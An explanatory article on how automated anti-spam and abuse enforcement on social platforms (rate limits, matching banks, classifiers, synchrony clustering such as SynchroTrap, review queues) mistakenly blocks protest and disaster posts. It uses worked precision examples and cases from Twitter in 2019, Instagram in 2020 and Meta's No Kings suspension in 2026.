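# When automated spam and abuse enforcement suppresses protest, disaster and activist content

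## How automated spam and abuse enforcement works

Social media platforms use software to find and act against spam, fake accounts and posts that break their rules. The software usually catches what it is meant to catch, such as a network of accounts selling counterfeit goods or one operator running hundreds of fake accounts. During a protest, a crackdown or a flood, however, many real people post similar things within a few hours, and the software can mistake them for abusers. The platform may then hide or remove their posts, block a hashtag, or lock their accounts when they most need them.

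Legitimate collective action here means real people acting together openly, whatever their cause. They may agree on an hour for posting, share a template message or urge everyone to use one hashtag, so long as the accounts belong to the people they appear to belong to and nobody hides who is behind the effort. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for accounts that work together while deceiving others about who they are or what they are doing. A covert operation may take over a genuine group, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a rule change meant to let uninvolved communities stay online when that happens. Individual posts within a genuine movement can still be unacceptable, for example if they contain threats.

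Most of the public evidence concerns Meta, because Meta has disclosed the most. The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds through a trust, rules on selected moderation decisions and makes policy recommendations. These recommendations are non-binding, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s Oversight Board probes fairness in account shutdowns*. The Board cannot hear every appeal. According to its *Public Comments Portal*, it prioritizes cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies.

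### Why platforms automate

People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), far more than the company's thousands of reviewers could read. In evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Meta (2026) said it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, and that its software had found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. The quarterly figure varies widely, from 1.4 billion in late 2024 to 687 million in the second quarter of 2025. In a report on its work against disinformation in Europe, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts still made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people at the end of 2025.

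Other platforms work at a similar scale. TikTok removed 184 million videos and acted against 86 million fake accounts in the first quarter of 2026, according to Nepali Times' *TikTok Q1 report*. IT-Online reported that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the previous quarter, 152.6 million (87%) of them through automated systems, and reinstated 8.4 million of the total after further review. Google's *Transparency Report* shows that YouTube removed 1.25 billion comments in a single quarter.

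None of these totals measures accuracy. They vary with spammers' tactics, as Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* acknowledges in its pages on spam, and with changes in company policy. Facebook's spam removals fell steeply from 730 million at the end of 2024 as Meta retreated from proactive enforcement of its less serious rules, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The totals do show that case-by-case investigation could not replace the software. The six covert networks Meta reported disrupting in the first half of 2026 comprised only about 1,450 Facebook accounts, 199 pages and 704 Instagram accounts.

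### From upload to outcome

Suppose a student at a march uploads a photograph of the crowd, with a slogan and a hashtag that thousands of others are using. The sequence of checks below is simplified, since a platform can run several at once and repeat them after the post is published.

The early checks concern the account more than the picture. Software checks the account's age, how fast it has been posting, whether it repeats itself and what it links to. A rate limit, which caps how often an account can act in a given time, can stop the upload outright. Meta's *Spam* policy forbids posting, sharing, engaging with content or creating accounts and groups "at very high frequencies", whether by script or by hand. The policy gives no number for "very high". It also allows Meta to restrict slower accounts that show other signs of spam, and gives repetitive content as an example.

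Software then compares the photograph with a matching bank, a store of banned images and videos whose copies the platform removes automatically. (Meta calls its version a Media Matching Service bank.) *Common Automation Models*, a TSPA guide for people who work in moderation, explains that comparing large files directly is slow. Platforms therefore compare hashes, short digital fingerprints computed from each file. Similarity matching can also find altered copies, such as an image with a new border. A match doesn't show why someone posted the file. The TSPA guide gives the example of footage that a terrorist group uses as propaganda and a human rights group uses to document war crimes.

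Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) shows a misleading image about public health, a screenshot of that image with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a near-identical image in which two small word changes make the headline true. Software that matches images loosely enough to catch the screenshot may also remove the accurate version. Meta warns that if the technology is too aggressive, it will remove "millions of non-violating posts".

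A photograph that matches nothing in the bank still goes through classifiers, software that scores how likely a post or account is to break a rule and is trained partly on past decisions by human reviewers. At Meta, one model estimates whether a post is hate speech, for instance, and a different system determines whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. That decision depends on a confidence threshold, the score above which the platform acts automatically. In a hypothetical example, a platform might delete anything scoring 0.95 or more, send anything between 0.7 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and leave the rest alone.

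Companies set these thresholds and can change them. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would require "much higher confidence" before removing posts (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). Meta also plans to replace older systems with newer ones, but only where the newer ones have consistently outperformed them in testing (*Transforming content enforcement with AI*, 2026). The newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the earlier ones covered about 80 languages.

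If the student's post crosses a threshold, the platform acts on it and may also record a strike, which is a penalty against the account that can lead to restrictions or suspension. The platform may also send the student a notice and offer an appeal.

### Behaviour and content

The checks on the student's account and on the photograph are two types of enforcement. Behavioural systems assess speed, repetition, account age and links, and can do so without analysing the post's content. Content systems analyse what the post says or shows.

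Meta told the UK committee that when it removes covert networks it focuses on "behaviour, not content". There is a good case for this, because a rule that ignores opinions is harder to use against a particular opinion. But it also ignores why people act alike. During a protest, newcomers open accounts to follow events, and participants paste the same text and share the same legal-aid link. Under its *Inauthentic sharing* rule, Meta reduces the reach of "coordinated, artificial distribution of the same content at high rates" across seemingly separate accounts or pages. Without the word "artificial", that would describe a petition drive fairly well, and software has to infer artificiality from the pattern of sharing.

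Content systems make mistakes for different reasons. Protesters chant slogans with violent words in them, film injuries and name banned organisations, sometimes to condemn them. Meta removed in error, and later restored, an Instagram post mentioning Abdullah Öcalan, a founding member of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, in a case that reached the Oversight Board in 2021 (Meta, *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications*, 2025). Graphic footage also becomes more common when there is more violence to film. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes a rise in violent and graphic material on both Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2026 to "real world events".

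### Counting mistakes

Suppose 100 messages arrive in an email inbox and 20 of them are junk. The filter moves 20 messages to the junk folder, but two of those are a dentist's reminder and a wedding invitation. These two are false positives, legitimate items that the system treats as abusive. The two junk messages left in the inbox are false negatives, abusive items that the system lets through. Precision is the share of flagged items that are abusive, in this case 18 out of 20, or 90%. Raising the filter's threshold would probably keep the invitation in the inbox but also let in more junk.

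The precision Meta reports for its own enforcement happens to be close to 90%. Meta defines enforcement precision as correct removals divided by all removals, and put it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. When it first published the measure, for the third quarter of 2025, Meta said that about one removal in ten was a mistake, but that mistaken removals amounted to less than one in every thousand pieces of content posted. The second rate is much lower because most posts are never flagged.

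The figure is a global average, so it can hide higher error rates in a particular week or for a particular group. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mention that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025. Even when the software works as designed, a burst (a sudden rise in the volume of similar posts or actions) can move the error rate for the people involved far from the average.

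### What a platform can do, and what the user learns

Removal is only one of the available penalties, and some of the others are hard for the affected person to notice.

| Action | What happens | What the user usually learns |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked action | The platform refuses a post, share or follow, often because the account has hit a rate limit | An on-screen message when the attempt fails |
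| Removed post | The post disappears for everyone | A notice, though a spam removal may bring none |
| Hidden comment | Other readers no longer see the comment, or see it only if they look for it | Often nothing |
| Reduced reach | The post stays up, but feeds and recommendations show it to fewer people | Often nothing |
| Blocked hashtag | A search for the tag returns nothing, or only some posts | At most a message to people who search; those who used the tag may hear nothing |
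| Suspended account | The owner cannot post or log in, for a time or permanently | A notice, sometimes with a reason and a way to appeal |

Demotion and delisting (keeping a post out of search results or recommendations) are much harder for users to detect than a removed post or a suspended account. Leerssen's *An end to shadow banning?* connects them to users' complaints of shadow banning. Platforms routinely use both against spam. Facebook makes comments less visible when it detects what it calls "coordinated fake engagement" (BetaNews, *Meta is taking steps to reduce ‘spammy content on Facebook’*, 2025). It took action against about 500,000 accounts for inauthentic behaviour and spam, including by demoting comments and limiting distribution (The Nightly, *Meta removes 10 million Facebook profiles in effort to combat spam*). YouTube holds back comments that it is confident are spam until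 the channel's owner approves them.

Under Meta's *Account Integrity* policy, users receive a notification each time the company removes content. In practice, Meta may send no notice when it removes high-volume deceptive content such as spam and phishing. Meta says it notified users of over 90% of eligible removals on Facebook and over 95% on Instagram in early 2025, but these figures exclude removals of such content. The company cites an exemption in the European Union's Digital Services Act for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". Article 17 of that law, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, otherwise requires platforms to give users a clear statement of reasons for removals, demotions and suspensions, and to mention any use of automation.

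The notification exemption should not apply to a protest post, because the post is not commercial. But if software mistakes the post for spam, the platform may treat it as spam and not notify its author. People whose posts are wrongly flagged as spam are therefore among the least likely to find out, and their cases may never be counted in the notification figures.

The notices that platforms send users may explain little about enforcement decisions. In *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), a complaint against Facebook under the EU's Digital Services Act, the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte argued that users often cannot tell why the platform suspended an account or removed a post, which leaves them little to argue with on appeal.

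Repeated removals can lead to account restrictions. On Facebook, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts* (2024), a first strike usually brings a warning and the next few limit particular features. The seventh stops the user from creating content for a day, and the tenth for 30 days. But Meta's *Disabling accounts* page mentions 30-day restrictions after five strikes. The Oversight Board criticised this contradiction in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision on a permanent account ban. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for policy violations, and that the only restriction before permanent disablement is a block on live broadcasting. Meta can also disable an account after a single violation if it is serious enough.

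In an appeal, a user asks the platform to review its decision. If Meta agrees that it made a mistake, it restores the post and cancels the strike. Sources disagree about who conducts the review. Meta said in March 2026 that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, while Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that the only way to contest a wrongful ban is often more AI. Both could be right if software settles many appeals before they reach a person. The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on its account-ban case, and many described automatic rejections or no explanation. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the comments cannot show how common the problem is. The Board's charter does not currently let it hear such complaints as appeals.

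### Errors and deliberate removals

Automated removals can work as intended. Governments ask platforms to restrict posts under national law, and software can carry out those restrictions. Meta restricted more than 27 million pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram under local laws in the second half of 2025, some of them through automated blocks that hide content from users in Indonesia. A platform may also correctly enforce one of its own rules against an activist who thinks the rule is unjust. Such a removal is not a false positive, though the activist's objection may be a good reason to change the rule.

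Notices only partly help users distinguish classifier errors from removals prompted by a government. Meta says it notified nearly all affected users when it restricted content under local law in early 2025. But a government can also report a post for breaking Meta's own rules, and the company's notification figures do not separate removals that began this way from those that began with an ordinary user's report. An activist who knows only that a post about a demonstration has disappeared cannot tell whether a classifier made a mistake or an official complained about the post.

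## Why a sudden burst of similar posts looks like abuse

Spam is profitable only if it is cheap to send, so a spammer writes one message and sends it quickly from many accounts before the platform shuts them down. Anti-spam software looks for signs of this behaviour. People organising a march or a flood rescue produce many of the same signs, because they also post one message from many accounts in a short time. A burst also involves far more ordinary people, which gives the software more chances to flag someone by mistake.

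### What spammers and protesters have in common

Speed is the easiest signal to measure. A spammer earns more by sending more, and a script can post or follow faster than any person, so platforms set rate limits. But a volunteer relaying rescue requests during a flood also posts far more often than usual, and so does an organiser telling hundreds of people where a march begins. Rapid reading can look suspicious too. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, during its national day of action. Meta gave two explanations, and in both its software had reacted to a rate of activity. It first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. A day later it blamed bursts of automated reading by a tool that used Claude, Anthropic's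 AI model, and said its systems had acted wrongly. The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026) put the reading speed at roughly four times normal human browsing.

Spammers repeat the same text and pictures because new material takes time to make. Protesters repeat slogans because slogans are meant to be repeated. Disaster volunteers copy appeals because anyone who rewords a shelter's address or a rescue team's phone number may get it wrong. One common measure of repetition, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of items two sets share by the number of distinct items across both. Suppose volunteers circulate an appeal of 20 different words and each changes only the street name. Any two versions share 19 of 21 distinct words, a score of about 0.9. Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, deleted near-duplicate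 comments at a threshold of 0.85 when they built a collection of posts about Bangladesh's 2024 uprising. This is a sensible way to clean a dataset, but it would also remove most copies of a chant.

Shared links are a strong clue that posts are spam because most spam tries to send people to a particular page, such as a shop or a fake login form. A movement also needs to send people to one page, which might be a petition or a map of open shelters. *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (Magelinski, Ng and Carley, 2021) searched 9.9 million tweets for accounts that used the same links, hashtags or mentions within five minutes of one another. Some of the strongest connections were between people promoting a petition against single-use plastic, which Greenpeace Mexico helped sponsor and more than 275,000 people had signed.

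Platforms have good reason to suspect new accounts. Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020), working at Facebook, describe how abusers create accounts and befriend real users before they begin the abuse. A platform that waits for the abuse to begin therefore acts too late. The accounts may also look harmless individually. According to LinkedIn's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016), a single operator may create thousands of them, so the company groups accounts that share characteristics and then scores each group. A protest also produces new accounts, some from newcomers and some from established users who open a second account to hide their identity. Many of these accounts will share a sign-up week and a city, and perhaps a university network.

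User reports are useful because people complain about spam, but a protest's opponents can also report posts, and can organise to do so. A count of reports measures how many people objected to a post, whatever their reason. Each report can also add to reviewers' workload. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper on Facebook's review queues, explains that two users who report the same post at different times create two review jobs.

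### Synchronised timing and SynchroTrap

Facebook built SynchroTrap to find accounts that act together, using their timing as evidence of abuse. The system is more than a decade old and may not reflect Meta's current software. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) suggest that attackers synchronise their accounts for financial reasons. Attackers rent machines for limited periods or use infected computers that may go offline at any moment, and their customers order a certain number of likes or followers by a deadline. Fake accounts therefore act in batches, often from a small set of internet addresses. Cao and colleagues compared 450 accounts promoting diet pills with 450 randomly chosen ordinary accounts. Over a week, the ordinary users' photo uploads were much more spread out across time and internet addresses.

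SynchroTrap turned this difference into a test:

1. Two actions match if they involve the same thing, such as a page or an internet address, and happen within a set window, such as an hour.
2. For each pair of accounts, the system divides the matched actions by all the different actions the two accounts took over a longer period, such as a week. This is Jaccard similarity again.
3. It links pairs whose similarity exceeds a cut-off and gathers all linked accounts into clusters.
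4. It discards small clusters and treats the large ones as malicious. Facebook's security team set the dividing line at 200 accounts.

In August 2013 the system found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts, most of which Facebook's other defences had missed. Security specialists inspected random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the sampled accounts were malicious in each of the five types of activity the system covered.

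The design relies on ordinary users doing different things at different times. That is less true during a protest, particularly for newcomers, who have few other actions to set them apart. Suppose two people open accounts on the day of a march, like the same three pages within the hour and like nothing else that week. All of their actions match, so their similarity is 1. If two established users like the same three pages but each also has 17 likes that don't match, their similarity is 3/37, or about 0.08. Clusters can also grow by chaining. If one account resembles a second and the second resembles a third, all three belong to the same cluster, even if the first and third never acted alike.

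SynchroTrap had safeguards against such mistakes. It looked for similarity over a sustained period, could overlook accounts with too little activity, and cancelled only those actions that matched the rest of the cluster. It covered likes, follows, logins, photo uploads and app installations, but not the text of posts. Posts about a single afternoon's march would probably not have triggered it. Faster systems that look for abrupt changes are more likely to make these mistakes. In a statement quoted by SlashGear (2020), Instagram blamed technology that detects "rapidly increasing activity" for wrongly blocking users of #blacklivesmatter in June 2020.

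Magelinski and colleagues defend synchrony as a relatively safe signal because real people find it very hard to achieve. This argument is persuasive for accounts that repeatedly post at the same time, but a single coincidence means much less in a large crowd. If people post 100,000 times under one hashtag over ten hours, each five-minute window will contain more than 800 posts on average, even if nobody coordinates.

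### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. On an ordinary day, 10,000 spam accounts and one million ordinary accounts are active on a platform. Its rate limit is exceeded by 90% of the spam accounts and 0.1% of the ordinary ones, so it correctly flags 9,000 accounts and wrongly flags 1,000. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, is therefore 90%.

Then a protest begins. Three million ordinary accounts are active, and 2% of them exceed the limit because people are posting more often. The software now wrongly flags those 60,000 accounts. It hasn't changed and still catches the same 9,000 spammers, but they are only 13% of the 69,000 accounts flagged.

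The general formula is:

**precision = (S × c) / (S × c + L × w)**

Here *S* is the number of active spam accounts and *c* is the share of them that the system flags. *L* is the number of active legitimate accounts and *w* is the share of them that it wrongly flags. The formula separates the effect of more people from the effect of changed behaviour.

| Situation | Spam accounts flagged | Ordinary accounts flagged | Precision |
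|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Three times as many people, usual behaviour | 9,000 | 3,000 | 75% |
| Usual number of people, protest behaviour | 9,000 | 20,000 | 31% |
| Protest day | 9,000 | 60,000 | 13% |
| Protest day with a higher limit | 6,000 | 6,000 | 50% |

The change in behaviour increases mistakes more than the rise in the number of people does, but the two effects multiply. Three times as many people, each twenty times as likely to exceed the limit, produce sixty times as many mistakes. To keep 90% precision while catching the same 9,000 spammers, the platform could wrongly flag only about 0.03% of ordinary accounts, a lower rate than on a quiet day.

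The last row shows what happens if the platform raises the limit so that only 60% of spammers and 0.2% of ordinary accounts exceed it. The number of people wrongly caught drops by 54,000, and 3,000 more spammers escape. Sparing 18 people for each extra spammer looks like a good trade, but that ratio depends on most of the protesters in the example being only slightly above the old limit and most of the spammers being far above it. If spammers kept just above the limit and organisers posted hundreds of times an hour, raising it would release many spammers and few organisers.

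The 2% is also an average over everyone. The person coordinating the medics is more likely to reach a posting limit, perhaps by noon, than someone who looks at the hashtag twice.

Real classifiers have a similar problem with fixed thresholds. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tests fake-news classifiers on topics missing from their training data. The best classifier's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of fake articles caught, fell from 0.99 to 0.81. It kept much of its ability to rank fake articles above genuine ones, but the old threshold no longer worked, partly because the proportion of fake articles had changed. To reset the threshold, a platform would need correctly labelled examples of the new material, which it does not have in the first hours of a crisis.

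### The review queue

Human review could correct these mistakes if it happened quickly enough. Suppose the platform's staff can review 5,000 flagged accounts a day. They would need two days to review the ordinary day's 10,000 flags, but about fourteen to review the protest day's 69,000, finishing long after the march has ended. The higher limit produces 12,000 flags, which would take less than two and a half days. These figures assume that no new flags arrive during the review. If 10,000 arrived every day, staff would never clear them, and the platform would have to leave many decisions to software.

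Delays can become serious well before a queue overflows, because reviewers with almost no spare time cannot catch up after a busy spell. Makhijani and colleagues simulated a reassignment of Facebook's reviewers that raised the share of their time spent working from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average wait rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. The paper says the simulator can also test a rise in demand, such as during an election.

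In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) argue that the fixed thresholds platforms commonly use to send posts to reviewers are inefficient because the numbers of posts and available reviewers fluctuate. They propose sending a post to a reviewer only when the expected benefit outweighs the delay to other posts. In their simulations, this worked substantially better than rules that ignored congestion. Their model counts both removing a harmless post and failing to remove a harmful one as losses.

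Whether and when a post gets reviewed also depends on how the platform orders its queue. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025), a paper partly by Meta researchers, describes three methods that platforms use. One ranks posts by how likely they are to break the rules. The others also consider how many views a post has just received or will probably receive. All three aim to stop people from seeing harmful posts, and some posts may never reach a reviewer. A removed post gets no views, so unless the platform has a separate queue for possible mistakes, ranking by views gives it little reason to restore a wrongly removed post quickly.

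Large language models may now shorten the wait for review. By June 2026, they had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to a Financial Times report that Wallace cites. Meta told the newspaper that its models make 13% fewer errors than people. A model could process 69,000 flags much faster than human reviewers, which would help if it detected what the original software had missed, but if it judged the accounts by the same signals, it would confirm the same mistakes sooner. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, wrote in October 2026 that relying mainly on automated and crowdsourced oversight in a fast-moving election was "an untested proposition".

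### Old training data meets a new crisis

Content classifiers can add to the rate limit's errors, because they learn from past posts and a crisis produces new slogans, new images and new meanings for old words. Researchers use the term concept drift for a change over time in what a classifier is meant to recognise. Two research summaries, *Before the Outrage* (2025) and *HALTT* (2026), report that classifiers for abusive language become much less accurate as their training data ages. *Before the Outrage* adds that the drop is especially sharp when an event changes how people talk.

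Alim and colleagues measured how quickly this can happen. They collected about 200,000 Facebook and YouTube comments, most of them in Bangla, from July and August 2024, when protests in Bangladesh led to an internet blackout and the fall of the government, and serious, unrelated floods followed. Native speakers labelled each comment as positive, negative or neutral. Models trained on comments up to 5 August scored 19 to 28 F1 points lower on comments from the following weeks than models trained and tested on a mix of comments from the whole period. The early models were also trained on fewer comments, which may explain part of the gap.

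These models classified sentiment, not abuse, but a moderation system could plausibly make some of the same mistakes. Under a news post about 13 flood deaths, someone wrote "May Allah protect everyone." A model without special training labelled the comment negative, apparently because of the disaster words in the post above it. Context often helped, and models given the original post as well as the comment were 7 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

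Drift can make models miss more abuse rather than wrongly remove more posts. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Over that period, most became worse at recognising hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones. Replacing a word with a recent coinage, without changing the meaning, made six of the 20 models change their verdict more than 10% of the time. The strongest model tested, GPT-4o, has since been overtaken by several generations of newer ones. Similarly, in *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), a detector of spam text messages caught only 81% of the spam after spammers had changed their methods.

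Classifiers probably miss more abuse when abusers change their wording or methods, and flag more ordinary people by mistake when those people's behaviour changes. *DRIFT* (2026) gives an example from network security, where it tested a new detector for web addresses generated by malware. The detector still caught malicious addresses years after its training, but its false positives increased in 2024 and 2025, as did those of every other method in the comparison, because legitimate addresses had changed. This result is a closer analogy for protest than the hate-speech result, since a protest is mainly a change in ordinary people's behaviour, but it is still only an analogy.

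Mistakes can also end up in the data used to train later models. Lykouris and Weng point out that a moderation model learns only from the posts that people review. If software removes a protest slogan automatically and nobody appeals, no reviewer supplies the label that would correct the mistake. Cao and colleagues recommended using the accounts SynchroTrap caught to train other classifiers. That is reasonable at a precision of 99%, but at 13% most of the accounts labeled as abusive would belong to ordinary people.

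Software can warn that incoming posts have changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that, in 694 of 800 trials, detected a change and raised no alarm on an unchanged comparison stream. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier being monitored. A worldwide monitor might still miss a protest in one city. *DriftGuard* (2026) notes that harmful behaviour can change in small pockets while the text as a whole barely changes, and the same must be true of legitimate behaviour. An alarm also doesn't show whether the change comes from an attack or a demonstration.

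### How one error spreads

Matching banks can repeat a single mistake thousands of times. A classifier that wrongly removes 2% of protest posts leaves the other 98% online, but if someone wrongly adds a widely shared protest photograph to a bank, the software will remove almost every copy, including later uploads. Meta made this mistake with a Colombian cartoon criticising police violence. Restoring one copy does not solve the problem unless the platform also deletes the entry from the bank. Protest images are particularly vulnerable because people deliberately spread copies of them.

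Behavioural systems can make the same kind of error. SynchroTrap recorded what the accounts in a cluster shared, such as a page they had all liked or the internet addresses they used. Cao and colleagues explain that Facebook could turn these shared features into signatures for faster detectors, which would stop later attacks almost immediately. If the cluster were really a group of students, the signature might be their campaign's page or their university's network, and the detector could then flag people who were never in the cluster.

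When a post is wrongly removed, the resulting strike counts against the whole account. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software wrongly removes 2% of protest posts and an organiser publishes 50 in a week. The organiser can expect about one undeserved strike. On Facebook's published scale, seven strikes are enough to stop a user from posting for a day. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of seven would be below one in 10,000. But mistakes in a matching bank are not independent, so an organiser who shares the same wrongly banked photograph in seven groups could receive all seven strikes in an afternoon, unless the platform counts them as one offence. The organiser's record would then look like that of someone who keeps breaking the rules.

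### The cost of switching the defences off

The best argument against suspending anti-spam systems whenever a protest or disaster begins is that spammers follow crowds. A trending hashtag gives them a ready audience, and a disaster gives fraudsters a believable reason to ask for money. Magelinski and colleagues describe "hashtag hijacking", in which people attach a popular tag to a post to get more views. They also note that outsiders have organised political protests in the United States without the participants' knowledge. If a platform announced that it would lift its limits for every large protest, such people would know when to act.

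In the worked example, removing the limit on the protest day would spare 60,000 ordinary users and release 9,000 spam accounts. If each of those accounts sent 500 messages, people following the protest would have to pick through 4.5 million pieces of spam to find out which streets were safe. Raising the limit is a smaller concession, but it could still allow more abuse. Cao and colleagues calculated a ceiling on how much a network of fake accounts could do to a single target without SynchroTrap detecting it, and that ceiling rises in proportion to the rate limit.

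Spammers may also become more active during a crisis, which would make the flags more accurate. If the number of spam accounts in the example tripled to 30,000, precision on the protest day would rise from 13% to 31%. Returning to 90% would take 600,000 spam accounts, sixty times the usual number. In both cases the platform could trust its flags more, but the system would still block the same 60,000 people by mistake.

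A platform can reduce the harm of a mistake without changing the limit, by making the penalty easy to reverse. When SynchroTrap detected an account, Facebook required the user to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, or pass a check by text message. A wrongly flagged protester could pass in a minute and carry on posting. Some attackers could pass too. Depending on the type of activity, SynchroTrap caught 5% to 15% of the accounts twice, in some cases because attackers or the owners of hijacked accounts had cleared the first challenge. Someone in a flooded town where the phone network is down also couldn't receive the text message.

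## Protest accounts and hashtags blocked by anti-spam systems

Platforms rarely explain individual enforcement decisions in public, but Twitter in 2019, Instagram in 2020 and Meta in October 2026 each said that their own anti-spam or security software had blocked protest content by mistake. These statements are direct evidence that genuine activism can trigger such systems, though they are brief and come from the companies at fault. In the 2026 case, Meta gave one cause on Saturday and a different one on Sunday.

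### Twitter before the Tiananmen anniversary, 2019

In the days before 4 June 2019, the thirtieth anniversary of the Chinese army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square, Twitter (now X) suspended a number of accounts whose owners criticised the Chinese government. Some users suspected that Beijing had organised mass reports against the accounts, and Marco Rubio, then a US senator, accused Twitter of acting as a Chinese government censor.

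Twitter's public policy team responded on 1 June that the suspensions were routine action against spam, inauthentic behaviour and ban evasion (opening a new account after a suspension). It said that such action sometimes catches legitimate users and that the Chinese authorities had not mass-reported the accounts. The company apologised and said it was reversing its errors.

Twitter did not say in its statement how many accounts it had wrongly suspended, how long they had been offline or which signal had triggered the suspensions. Like the operators of fake accounts, many dissidents write under invented names, open new accounts when they lose old ones and connect through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Twitter also faced real abuse in the same language. In August 2019 it announced it had removed 936 accounts belonging to a Chinese state-backed campaign against the Hong Kong protests.

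### #blacklivesmatter on Instagram, June 2020

On 1 June 2020, a week after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, Instagram users who tried to post or reshare with #blacklivesmatter saw the message "Action Blocked". In a statement reported by SlashGear, Instagram said that it uses technology to detect rapid increases in activity as a defence against spam, and that this technology had blocked the posts by mistake after use of the hashtag rose sharply. Instagram said it was fixing the problem as quickly as it could.

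A filter that reacts to a hashtag's growth can block someone who is posting for the first time in a month. Users can stay under a rate limit by posting more slowly, but they can't control how fast a hashtag grows, so a clean record and good behaviour on the day offer little protection.

Instagram did not say when the blocking began or ended, or how many people it affected. Nor did it explain why its software stopped some users from posting under the hashtag while a great many others could. It is also unclear whether Instagram fixed the problem by exempting this one hashtag, which would have left the next movement just as exposed, or by changing how the detector treats any sudden rise in activity.

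The hashtag had a second problem the next day, which no filter caused. Millions of people posted a plain black square for a campaign called Blackout Tuesday, and many added #blacklivesmatter. Activists asked them to stop because the squares were pushing protest information out of view. The posts were sincere, but they affected anyone searching the tag for news much as a flood of spam would. A platform that removes its surge filter for a protest therefore risks letting useful posts get buried, even if there are no spammers.

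A technical fault can also make a hashtag look blocked. At about the same time, TikTok apologised because #BlackLivesMatter and #GeorgeFloyd appeared to have no views. It blamed a display error that also affected unrelated hashtags.

### The No Kings suspension, October 2026

Early in the afternoon of 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Donald Trump. The coalition was holding its fourth national day of action, which urged people to vote early in the midterm elections of 3 November. It said that millions of people took part in nearly 3,000 events across all 50 states.

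Two days later, the No Kings Coalition (2026) gave the times in an open letter to Zuckerberg. Meta's version comes from a Bloomberg report, *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (Business Standard, 2026), and from the two public statements reproduced in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026).

| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
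| 17 October, about 1:30 pm | Meta suspends the account. The page disappears and administrators cannot log in |
| About an hour later, by Meta's account | An automated review finds that the suspension was wrong |
| 3:03 pm | The page is visible again, and Meta admits the mistake in an email to the coalition |
| 5:41 pm (5:33 pm in Bloomberg's report) | Administrators regain access |
| Just after 6 pm | Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, blames high rates of posting, sharing or commenting |
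| 18 October | Stone blames bursts of reading by a tool that used Claude |

The page was hidden for about 90 minutes, but the organisers could not use it for more than four hours. During the second half of the outage, followers could read old posts, but the coalition could not add new ones or correct a wrong address. The lockout began at 1:30 p.m. in New York, or 10:30 a.m. in Los Angeles, and lasted into the afternoon on the West Coast. That night No Kings (2026) urged supporters to follow it on platforms that Meta does not own.

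The two sides also disagree about why the page came back. Meta credits an automated review, while the coalition says Meta acted "only after intense public backlash". Both could be true if the backlash prompted someone at Meta to run the review. Their timelines also differ slightly, because a review that restored the page about an hour after the suspension would have done so at around 2:30, half an hour before the coalition says it reappeared.

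### From posting to reading

Stone first said that accounts can set off automated systems when they post, share or comment "at very high frequencies", and that No Kings had done so in the lead-up to the day of action. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours, while also livestreaming to thousands of people. This did not fully answer Meta, which had also mentioned sharing and commenting. But the next day Stone gave the cause as reading rather than posting, which suggests that the coalition's doubts were justified.

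In the new explanation, Stone attributed the detection to Meta's "network security systems", a different kind of defence. Fast reading is a sign of scraping, in which a program copies large numbers of profiles and posts. Meta has good reason to stop scrapers, since they can collect personal data without people's consent. Another reason this explanation is more plausible than the first is that an account can read a great deal while posting very little.

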